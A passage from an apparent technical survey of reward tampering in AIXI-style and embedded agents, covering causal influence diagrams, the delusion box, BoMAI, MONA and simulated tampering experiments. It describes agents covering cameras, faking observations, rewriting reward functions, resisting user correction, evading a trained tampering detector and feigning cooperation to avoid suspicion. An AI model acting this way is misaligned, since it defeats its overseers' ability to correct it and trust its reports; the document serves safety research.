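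Learning more about itself might not remove the problem, because the agent may learn that it almost never covers the camera. Both models then give that action a tiny probability, and the ratio between the two probabilities could be anything. If the probability is one in a million under the distal model and one in ten thousand under the proximal model, considering the action multiplies the odds in favor of the proximal model by 100. This is a milder version of the 0/0 problem in the choice between $5 and $10. The agent gets an answer, but the answer depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities.

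### What the joint predictor can fail to learn

Wyeth and Hutter asked whether the joint predictor can learn a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, receives that number as its reward, and observes nothing else. A robot that has taken over its camera and holds up a card marked 0 or 1 at every step is in this situation.

AIXI's usual mixture must learn the rule that the reward equals the last action. This rule is one of its hypotheses, with some fixed starting weight $c$, and it predicts every reward with certainty. The mixture therefore gives the whole run of rewards a probability of at least $c$, however long the run is. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, for the joint predictor, this probability falls to zero on some sequence of actions. On that sequence, the joint predictor never becomes reliably certain that the next reward will equal the last action.

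The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about strings in which every second bit copies the bit before it. The copied bits are easy to predict, but the others may follow no computable rule, and a hypothesis about the whole string has to predict both kinds.

The joint predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs print part of the record and then run forever without printing more. Normalizing the predictor divides each probability by the total so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalized version learns every deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts, whatever the agent does, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1 along the actual history.

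Together, these two results show what goes wrong in the simple environment. Normalizing doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible rewards. Since the normalized version becomes certain of the right reward, the probability that the original joint predictor gives the wrong one must shrink to zero. The missing probability must belong to programs that stop before the reward arrives, so the joint predictor keeps giving some probability to the record ending there.

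The positive result concerns only rewards that follow the actions the agent takes. If the robot never covers the lens, the theorem holds whichever model the agent believes, so it doesn't settle the choice between the box and the camera. The result also covers only deterministic environments, and it is an open question whether the normalized version can learn about a camera that sometimes misreads a digit.

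In all these theorems, an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's behavior is too complex to be among its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything about the actions it would choose. The harmful action sequence can't be computable. Joint AIXI's actions aren't computable either, so this doesn't rule out joint AIXI producing such a sequence, but it might never do so. Nobody has shown whether joint AIXI learns well from the actions it would choose.

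Wyeth and Hutter also mention a variant, which they consider arguably more natural, that uses the same joint hypotheses but updates their weights only when a percept arrives. In the camera example, both models would keep a weight of 0.5 until the reward came. The variant also learns anything that AIXI's usual mixture can learn, including the rule that reward equals the last action. An agent can therefore have hypotheses about its own behavior and still run a clean experiment, as long as it doesn't count its actions as evidence.

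### Agents that can appear in their own hypotheses

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some weight to the truth. Bayesian predictions from such a prior converge to the correct ones along the actual history. AIXI's prior lacks a grain of truth whenever the world contains another AIXI, and joint AIXI's prior lacks one because the record contains its own actions.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, solved this problem for worlds that contain other agents. They gave the agent and its hypotheses access to the same imaginary device, a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what a program will probably print, even if that program consults the oracle itself. A program could use the oracle to predict which of two symbols it is more likely to print, and then print the other. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering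 at random. If it gives each answer half the time, the program prints each symbol half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, can model a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself, which could include the operator in the next room or a second machine that guards the camera. A computer can also approximate some reflective oracles more and more closely, though it can never determine how close the approximation is. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat the prospect of improving itself.

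Reflective AIXI keeps the boundary between agent and environment, and reward is still a designated input, so it can represent the distal and proximal models exactly as AIXI does. It changes its beliefs only when a percept arrives, so considering a test leaves the probability of each model at 0.5.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own behavior as well. It has one mixture $\xi$ of environments and another mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might be following. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define its choice as

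$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\;V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}\,a)$$

where $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the total reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI plans every later action, but Self-AIXI chooses only the next one and predicts the rest. They suggest that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing what we will end up doing.

Self-AIXI's actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.5 to following a restless policy, which covers the camera with probability 0.2, and 0.5 to following a steady one, which does so with probability 0.01. Considering the paper test raises the restless policy's weight to 0.95 and leaves the distal and proximal models at 0.5 each. The calculation is the same as for joint AIXI, but the conclusion is about the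 agent, which expects to cover the camera more often in future if it covers it now.

The 2023 paper argued that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI, but it assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was in the mixture $\zeta$. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a mixture for which this is true. The 2023 paper had also made a technical assumption about how the agent evaluates actions it doesn't take, and nobody had shown that this assumption ever holds.

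*A Model-Free Universal AI* removes the need for that assumption by having Self-AIXI explore, picking a random action with a small probability $\tau$ at each step. The paper proves that, given a grain of truth, the agent's expected future reward eventually comes within a small, $\tau$-dependent margin of the best possible.

The agent would sometimes test the distal model by accident while exploring. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and there are twenty actions, the agent takes each one at least once in 2,000 steps on average. A test that required five particular actions in a row would happen by chance only about once in $3\times10^{16}$ attempts. The theorem concerns the limit of infinite time, in which even this happens, but a real machine would have to run the test on purpose.

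The theorem also measures success from the agent's current situation. If random exploration has destroyed the reward channel and no action can earn more reward, the best possible future reward is zero, and the agent achieves it. So such a guarantee doesn't show that an agent can safely experiment on its own hardware.

The same paper introduces AIQI, an agent with no world model. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action directly from its past experience, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. AIQI can't represent a box or a camera as the source of its reward, so for AIQI the two models differ only in how much reward they predict will follow if it covers the lens. With the same kind of exploration and a grain of truth, AIQI also comes close to the best possible future reward, so an agent may learn to control its reward channel without a hypothesis about what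 the channel is.

### Universes that include the agent

Meulemans and colleagues use joint hypotheses, which they call universes. A universe $\lambda$ generates the agent's actions and its percepts together, and the agent updates its beliefs on both, as joint AIXI does. They measure how closely a prior links a policy $\pi$ to an environment $\nu$ by

$$S(\lambda)=\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

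For example, suppose the robot has two possible policies and there are only two universes, each with a weight of 0.5. One pairs the steady policy with the distal model, and the other pairs the restless policy with the proximal model. Then $S$ is $\log_2(0.5/0.25)$, or 1 bit, for each universe, and considering the paper test raises the proximal model's weight from 0.5 to 0.95. If all four pairings are possible, with a weight of 0.25 each, $S$ is zero and the proximal model's weight stays at 0.5. Meulemans and colleagues prove in general that if an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, it plans exactly like a dualistic agent.

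They also prove that Solomonoff's prior, which favors universes with short programs, never makes these beliefs independent. A universe in which two things work the same way has a shorter program, because the same code can describe both. An agent that weights universes by simplicity will therefore sometimes treat its actions as evidence about the rest of the world, even if its designers didn't intend this.

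Meulemans and colleagues welcome this because it allows copies of an agent to cooperate. In their example, an agent plays one round of a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A dualistic agent defects, because defecting earns a higher reward whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's will cooperate, and get 2 instead of 1.

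A camera and a wire aren't copies of the robot, so this argument doesn't carry over directly. But the robot's behavior and the camera's weakness could still have a common cause, since designers in a hurry might build both a restless robot and a badly protected camera. The robot's urge to cover the lens would then be some evidence that covering it works. If the urge instead comes from the robot's own calculation about the value of a test, the robot would have the same urge with a well-protected camera.

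According to Meulemans and colleagues, such an agent acts as if it were choosing which universe it lives in. Covering the camera can then look attractive partly because robots do so in universes where it is rewarded. If this is a mistake, the next reward corrects it, because the agent reduces the weight of every universe that predicted a different reward.

In the long run, the agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior contains the real universe, with the agent in it. To construct such a prior, the framework, called embedded universal predictive intelligence, introduces a reflective universal inductor. This alternative to the reflective oracle answers questions about the predictions of a mixture that includes programs using the inductor itself. An agent can consult the inductor only a limited number of times per action, so it plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on self-prediction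 after that.

Reward remains a designated part of each percept. The distal and proximal models are then two groups of universes that match in the past but differ in the reward that will follow if the agent covers the lens. The agent's hypotheses now include the agent itself, but the two models still predict the same part of the percept and can still conflict.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combined joint hypotheses with a reflective oracle in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. Like Self-AIXI, it chooses one action at a time and predicts the rest, so it doesn't assume that it will control everything it does later. Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time expecting to act as planned. Self-reflective AIXI can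 learn that its actions there don't match its intentions, and so avoid those rooms.

A proposed change to the reading code might impair the agent's later actions, as entering a room full of radiation could. Self-reflective AIXI could in principle predict that it would act badly after such a change, but it would need relevant experience, such as small faults that it had survived.

The same caution can stop an agent from doing something useful. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to reach another island and can swim well. The best plan is to jump in and swim. But the agent isn't certain that it would swim once in the water, and it would rather stay put than drown, so it may never jump and never find out whether it would swim. Similarly, an agent might decline the paper test because it doubts that it would make good use of the result. An agent that planned all its later actions wouldn't have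 this doubt, but it also couldn't learn about the radiation.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent of this kind acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing in the same way. He later marked the theorem as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and he doesn't think the theorem is true as stated. This gap is important for the paper test because an agent that has never covered its camera may go on underestimating what it would gain by doing so. Without the theorem, the agent's confidence in its own future choices doesn't guarantee that it will find out.

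He also found that reflective oracles make the difference between joint and separate beliefs less important than it seems. With an oracle, the joint distribution and the product of separate mixtures give any history the same probability, up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. In the camera example, one agent's prior may give the proximal model a weight of 0.95 and the other's a weight of 0.5, but neither agent rules out what the other believes.

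### The agent as bits on the world's tape

All of these agents have a reward input. Orseau and Ring had already proposed a theory of agents without one in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They begin with an agent whose code and memory the environment can rewrite. At each step, the agent proposes its next code, and the environment determines what code it gets. The environment can write anything into that code, including a record of recent events, so the agent doesn't need a separate channel for observations.

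They then let the environment run the code too. The agent is now just a string of bits $\pi_t$ in some part of the world, such as one tape of a Turing machine. Its value is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is the best available estimate of how the world behaves, $u$ is a utility function that scores the history of those bits, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much each moment counts. The best agent is the starting string $\pi_1$, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. The formula has no $\max$ operators for later steps, because after the start the world computes everything that happens. Orseau and Ring say that only the process that produces $\pi_1$, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice.

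They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so a good starting patch develops into something that can avoid or resist them. The utility function doesn't have to appear anywhere in the patch. The agent may also move away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may become unclear after the first step.

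| Agent | What its hypotheses predict | Does considering an action change the weights of its world models? | Is reward a designated input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts, given actions | No | Yes |
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts, given actions, in worlds that may contain its equals | No | Yes |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and actions, separately | No | Yes |
| Joint AIXI | Percepts and actions, together | Yes | Yes |
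| Agents in Meulemans and colleagues | Percepts and actions, together | Yes, unless the prior makes them independent | Yes |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Percepts and actions, together | Yes | Yes |
| Agents in Orseau and Ring | No hypotheses required | No separate actions to consider | No |

The distal and proximal models can be stated for every agent in the table except the last, Orseau and Ring's, where the nearest equivalent is a choice between two utility functions. Suppose a grid contains patterns for a box, a camera, a wire and a memory cell, and $\pi_t$ covers all of them after the first step, as the theory allows. One utility function scores the number on the box, and the other scores the number in the memory cell. The best starting string under the second function might overwrite the cell and then defend it, which would gain nothing under the first. Neither string has to learn which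 function applies, because whoever searches for the best string already uses that function. The theory therefore avoids the ambiguity that Cohen described, but only because its agents don't have to learn their goals.

The best string might still contain a learning program that treats one memory cell as its reward. That program could form distal and proximal models and try to test them, but the general theory would no longer guarantee that the cell keeps its role, or that the program that receives the result is the one that planned the test. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theory is useful as an account of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Deciding whether such a program faces a real choice between the two models would require describing that particular program and the part of the world that runs it.

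## Causal models that place the reward machinery in the world

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modified AIXI by letting the agent rewrite its own inputs, but kept it as a separate decision-maker. A year later, they made a larger change and replaced the agent with a string of bits on the world's tape. Other researchers have since used causal diagrams to study agents of the first kind. These diagrams place the reward machinery in the environment, and designers can use them to ask which parts of it the agent would gain by changing.

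### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. An inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and a device called the delusion box passes it on to the agent:

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent chooses the program $d_t$ as part of its action. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs whatever the agent chooses. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 function $d_s$, which describes the condition of a reward channel, is a later version of this idea.

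Ring and Orseau considered four agents that all plan as AIXI does but value different things. The first values reward, which is part of its observation, so it uses the delusion box to set the reward to 1 and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged. If honest work earns an average reward of $\bar r$, the agent will do this by the time its credence that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is about 71 per cent for an average of 0.6. The actual threshold may be lower, because this calculation assumes that honest work would earn the maximum reward in any world without a box.

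The second agent wants to reach a goal, preferably soon, and recognizes the goal by a certain string of observations, so it will use the box to produce that string. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the string takes three, a credence of 1 in 128 is enough for it to choose the box. The third agent wants to predict its observations correctly, so it uses the box to feed itself something predictable. Both of these agents stop observing the world, while the reward-seeking agent can still observe everything except its true reward.

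Only the fourth agent, whose goal is to learn as much as possible, has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau call these results arguments, not proofs, and assume that the agents have already explored enough to be confident that the box exists. The 2022 argument about distal and proximal models gives a reason why an agent would explore that much.

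Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code in the environment too, where events can overwrite it, although an imaginary computer outside the environment still runs it. An agent that can give itself the maximum reward at every step has only its code left to lose. They consider a simple case where the only other possible program always sets the reward to 0. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code. This fits Cohen's prediction that an agent in control of its reward would put its effort into defence.

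An agent that cares this much about its code may also stop experimenting. Suppose pressing a button deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once an agent that values only its survival thinks it likely enough that the button deletes its program, it will never press the button again, so it won't find out if the button later becomes harmless. By the same reasoning, an agent might hold up a sheet of paper but refuse any test involving its own program.

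### Drawing the incentives

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent can affect and what it is trying to increase. For the kitchen robot, let $A$ be its action, $F$ the state of the floor, $C$ the condition of the camera (including anything stuck over the lens), $I$ the image and $R$ the reward:

$$\begin{array}{ccccccc}
\boxed{A} & \rightarrow & F & \rightarrow & I & \rightarrow & \langle R\rangle\\
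 & \searrow & & \nearrow & & & \\
 & & C & & & &
\end{array}$$

The frame marks a decision, and the angle brackets mark the quantity the agent maximizes. Each arrow means one thing may directly affect another. An arrow into a decision would show what the agent knows when it decides. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if the image shows a clean floor. Sweeping works eight times in ten, so its average reward is 0.8, while covering the lens with a photograph of a clean floor always gives a reward of 1.

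Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined when an agent has an incentive to control something in such a diagram. The robot has an incentive to control the camera's condition, $C$, if its choice of action would still matter when the action could affect the reward only through $C$. They proved that this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $C$ to the reward. If there is such a chain, some choice of probabilities will create the incentive.

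If the designers put the camera behind strong glass, they delete the arrow from $A$ to $C$, and the robot has no incentive to tamper with the camera, whatever the probabilities are. It still has an incentive to control the image, but it can do so only by cleaning the floor. Everitt and colleagues also describe a remedy that doesn't limit what the agent can affect. A program that recommends posts may learn to change users' opinions if it earns reward for their clicks. Designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model, trained beforehand, predicts from the users' original opinions. The program can still change opinions, but doing so doesn't increase its reward.

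A diagram can rule out an incentive, but it can't show that one exists or how strong it is. An incentive to control something also doesn't imply an intention to control it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats whether the best policies would benefit from that control as a separate question from whether the agent chose its policy for that reason. Researchers also have to know the causal relations in advance, and relations that change are hard to express in a diagram. For example, if a robot learns to unscrew the glass, the arrow that its designers deleted has to be put back.

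Only the frame around $A$ still separates the agent from the world. Every other node in the diagram has a mechanism that determines its value, but the decision $A$ has none until the agent selects a policy. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering among the safety problems that researchers have modelled this way.

### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

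In the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, written with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, Everitt and Hutter treat the reward function as an object in the world, usually a program on a nearby computer that turns information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with either the function or its inputs. For example, if the program counts crumbs in a camera's images, the agent can tamper with the function by rewriting the program, or with the inputs by gluing a photograph over the lens.

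Whether something counts as either kind of tampering depends on what the designers had in mind. A camera blocked by a photograph still shows what is in front of it, but the photograph counts as tampering because the image no longer depends on the floor in the way the designers assumed.

The running example is a small grid on which a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, but the installed reward function rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The robot can visit the user, who corrects the function, or step on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A standard agent uses the switches to set both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

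One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to judge every future by the reward function it has now. Write $S_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ for the function installed then. At step $k$, a standard agent maximizes the first of these sums and Schmidhuber's maximizes the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

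An agent that maximizes the second sum gains nothing from installing a function that gives higher rewards, because its current function will not score the resulting world any higher. But its later choices will follow whichever function is installed by then. If the agent takes this into account, it has a reason to protect its current function, even from the user.

Another remedy is to make the agent learn what the user intends in a way its own actions can't bias. The agent can treat the intended reward function as hidden and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Or it can work out which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting there.

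| Design | What the best agent does on the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximizes reward from whatever function is installed later | Uses the switches, collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and foresees later changes | Avoids the user and the switches, collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores later changes | Leaves the switches alone, does not avoid the user, collects diamonds |
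| Treats the intended function as a hidden fact | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the function that a harmless policy would have led to | Collects diamonds |

The design in the third row works because the agent plans on the false assumption that it will choose every later action by its present standards, much as AIXI plans as if nothing can overwrite its policy. If the agent predicted its own behavior accurately, it would belong in the second row and would resist correction.

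These results depend on conditions that Everitt and Hutter state. The installed function must be private, affecting the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if an engineer reads the function and acts on its contents, since the agent might then change the function to look cooperative. In every design except the one in the third row, the function (or the user's corrections) must also provide no information about how the world works. Rewards must depend on the state of the world, not on which function is installed at the time. This last condition excludes by definition the most proximal hypothesis in the five-link chain, that the reward is whatever the code returns.

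Protecting the inputs takes a different remedy. As an answer to the delusion box, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed that an agent calculate its utility from its model of the world, using observations only to keep the model accurate. Hibbard's dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about the dogs themselves rather than what he could see. A kitchen robot designed this way that glued a photograph over its lens would still believe that the floor was dirty, and would score itself accordingly. Designers could in principle write a function that sees the whole history and gives reward only if the agent has followed one particular policy, but this is less useful because they might as well program the policy directly.

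Hibbard supported this claim with two examples. Everitt and Hutter proved that the agent has no incentive to corrupt its own model if the reward function is fixed, the model is private and the agent ignores later changes to it. The function must also interpret the model correctly. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a function written for the first would reward the opposite behavior if applied to the second.

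### Who has to tell the box from the camera

Cohen's argument takes a different form in these models. Everitt and Hutter represent an agent's uncertainty about its reward function as a hidden quantity that the agent can learn about only from past rewards. The distal and proximal models are two possible values of that quantity. An agent that judges futures by a known function has no such uncertainty. It may know every link from the box to the memory cell, and know that a sheet of paper marked 1 would put a 1 in the cell. But if its function scores the number on the box, and the box shows 0.6, it expects a score of 0.6 with or without the paper. It would spend time on the test and learn nothing about its goal.

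As with Kosoy and Appel's loss functions, the 2022 argument does not apply, but the designers have to specify the quantity themselves. If the agent learns its own model of the world, the designers must also find the box in that model. Hibbard suggested that they give the agent descriptions, pictures or sounds to match with structures in its model, and he accepted that the agent fails if nothing matches.

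It might also match the wrong thing. Suppose the designers record thousands of the agent's belief states and label each with the number on the box. If the lens was always clear, the labels fit both a function that reads off the agent's belief about the box and one that reads off its belief about the image. The designers' data then has the same ambiguity.

People who label the agent's belief states can resolve this ambiguity better than Cohen's agent, whose test could refute only the distal model, because they can look at the box themselves. If they hold up a card marked 1 and label the resulting belief state 0.6, they refute the function that reads the image, so the evidence can favor the distal model. This works only if the agent can't reach the labels. Even then, the learned function may be wrong when a lens is covered in an unfamiliar way, and a capable agent could search for belief states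 that the function misreads.

Designers who treat the intended reward function as a hidden fact must also specify in advance how the user's corrections depend on it. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the function or the rewards it would give. The designers could assume that the user acts more or less rationally, but corrections that the agent has tampered with may not look like those of a rational user.

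Designers might also test which variable a finished system values. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that researchers often assume the causal model, and they offer a way to infer it from experiments. In their example, a mouse on ice wants cheese. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse goes, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

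In the example of the box and the camera, the designers would disconnect the image from the box, let the agent learn this, and then change how its actions affect the box. The agent will adjust its behavior if it values the number on the box, but not if it values the image. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies decisions and goals if, among other things, every agent behaves optimally after each change. A trained program whose policy no longer changes can't adjust, so the designers would have to retrain it after each change, and they would learn what the training process selects for.

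Agents may not respond openly in the most important cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that expects to seize its reward later may pursue its assigned task until then only to avoid suspicion. Such an agent could act as if it valued the box throughout the experiment.

### A room with one door

Everitt and Hutter do not expect designers to be able to isolate a reward process indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Cohen and colleagues combined isolation with a short horizon in BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), their 2021 agent that shares a sealed room with its operator. The operator types in the rewards from a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage around the outside to block radio signals. If the operator presses the button to leave,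 the door opens only after the agent has received a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

In the diagram of this arrangement, no chain of arrows runs from an action through the outside world to a reward the agent is trying to increase. But Cohen and his co-authors warn that this does not guarantee good behavior, because the agent plans with its own world model, which might contain an arrow that the real world lacks. In one such model, the reward is whatever the memory cell holds.

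The penalty on memory is meant to make such models unlikely. It applies only to the tape that a model uses during an episode, and between episodes the model can also use an unlimited tape. A model that treats the outside world as frozen while the door is shut can therefore wait until the episode ends to simulate what happened outside, without penalty.

They call a world model benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the episode's actions. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as $\beta$, the penalty factor for each extra cell, approaches zero. The proof has three steps:

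1. The model that BoMAI plans with eventually becomes as accurate as one likes about what follows from its actual behavior.
2. If $\beta$ is small enough, that model almost certainly ends up using no more space than a perfectly accurate one.
3. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more space than that, so BoMAI's model must be benign.

The third step is the assumption that the paper supported with only preliminary evidence. The first step also requires BoMAI's hypotheses to include the true environment.

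BoMAI also explores differently from Cohen's 2022 agent. In an ordinary episode it plans with the single most probable world model, so it has no reason to run an experiment that would distinguish between models, such as holding up a sheet of paper to see what happens. In exploratory episodes a human mentor chooses the actions. These episodes become rarer as there is less to learn, and Cohen and his co-authors prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

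The theorem does not cover how BoMAI behaves before its model becomes benign. Cohen and his co-authors expect it to learn quickly that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there, but they offer this only as an intuition. The room also still contains a reward channel, which consists of the operator's judgement, the keyboard and the computer. Within the room, "the reward is what the operator honestly thinks" and "the reward is what the operator types" remain different hypotheses, and BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing whether or not it is correct. It might even threaten to cause harm outside. Cohen and his co-authors reply that the operator could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving the room.

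A more practical method keeps the short horizon without the room. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its next action plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful that action will be later. The paper uses a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. In the paper's simulations, an ordinary agent covers a camera so that it can collect false rewards afterwards. An agent trained with MONA would gain from covering the camera only if that action itself earned an immediate reward or the overseer's approval. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what the action will do.

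## Simulated agents whose inputs lie within reach

A causal diagram shows what an agent could gain by tampering, but whether a real program finds that gain depends on how it plans or learns. Several researchers have built small simulated worlds in which the agent can alter its reward or the process that produces it. Their experiments also show whether an agent needs the distal and proximal models to capture its reward channel.

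### Planners and a blue tile

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI and gradually embeds it in its environment through a series of causal diagrams. At first, the agent's actions can affect its reward signal and its observations as well as the world. The next diagram adds the reward function and the observation function, which a programmer installs and the agent can rewrite. So far the agent gains nothing from false observations, because its reward doesn't depend on them. In a later diagram, the reward is computed from the observations, so the agent can gain by faking them. In the last diagram, the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, and the agent might edit the memory that stores a belief or the routine that updates it.

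The experiments covered everything except the changes to beliefs. They ran in a simulator called AIXIjs, whose agent approximates AIXI by sampling possible futures. The world is a square grid, from 7 to 20 cells wide, with walls and a dispenser that sometimes gives a reward when the agent steps on it. Moving carries a small penalty, and bumping into a wall carries a larger one. Stepping on one blue tile alters the agent's machinery. Depending on the version, the tile sets the reward signal to the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely (roughly $10^{16}$), makes the reward function return its maximum everywhere, or fills the agent's observations with high-reward tiles.

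In each version the agent went to the blue tile, though not in every run. Majha and colleagues give no success rates, but they report that the agent tampered consistently once they let it plan far enough ahead.

This agent knew the whole grid from the start except for the dispenser's location, so its world models differed only about that and didn't include rival accounts of where reward comes from. Planning further ahead was enough to bring it to the tile, which suggests that its models already included the tile's effect. The agent therefore had no reason to run Cohen's experiment with the sheet of paper. The simulation supports the last part of his argument, that a planner which knows how to control its reward signal will do so, but it doesn't test the part about learning.

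Majha and colleagues count an agent as partially embedded if its actions directly affect its rewards, observations or beliefs as well as the world. Even their most embedded agent uses a program that no tile can alter to choose its actions. They acknowledge that their diagrams assume objective action and observation channels, and so leave out agents that might define those channels differently.

### Blocks that store the reward

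A learning program without a world model can only discover tampering by accident. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a simulated 3D world to study this. A pair of blocks on the floor stores each reward as the distance between them, and there is no separate reward channel. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block changes a single reading, while moving the other changes every later reading.

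Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several agents there on the same task. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple is worth 10 and ends the episode, but it lies behind a door that opens only when the agent stands on a sensor. The best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

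| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it had just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, sent securely | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the top row ignored the apples and carried the blocks away. It read rewards roughly 300 times larger than those of the agent with a secure channel. That agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its rate of 6 per cent is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

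The detector was a neural network trained on examples to recognize tampering. When Uesato and colleagues tested it on an agent that had not trained against it, it caught every case. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The approval scores rate how good an action is overall, and the agent tries to maximize only the next score, much as in MONA. Such an agent still tampered when collecting apples brought it close to the blocks. The remedy in the fourth row is to choose two actions independently from the same policy, carry out one and ask for approval of the other. If $k$ is the action asked about, $\delta(s,k)$ its true approval in state $s$ and $c$ the error from the moved blocks, the agent reads

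$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c$$

Moving a block raises the score of whatever action the agent asks about. On average, no action gains an advantage over the others, so learning follows the true approval. This works without any hypothesis about the channel, but it requires that the error not depend on the question. Uesato and colleagues think this condition is too strong for many real settings. For example, an action might raise the score only when the agent asks about that action. The approval also came from a network trained on the true rewards, which real designers would not have.

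Each result averages only two training runs, or three for the agent in the top row, whose tampering rate varied by 20 per cent between runs. Chance also played a smaller part in the discovery of tampering than it may seem, because Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples. When the blocks were too far away, agents never explored enough to discover tampering.

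### A button that satisfies every need

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether tampering is a threat when it can earn only a small, fixed amount, using a reward modelled on bodily needs. In one task, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the other, KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns up to 1, and less the longer it takes.

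The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_i$ starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The total drive is $D=h_1^2+h_2^2+h_3^2$, and the extra reward at each step is the amount by which $D$ falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, everything but the ends cancels:

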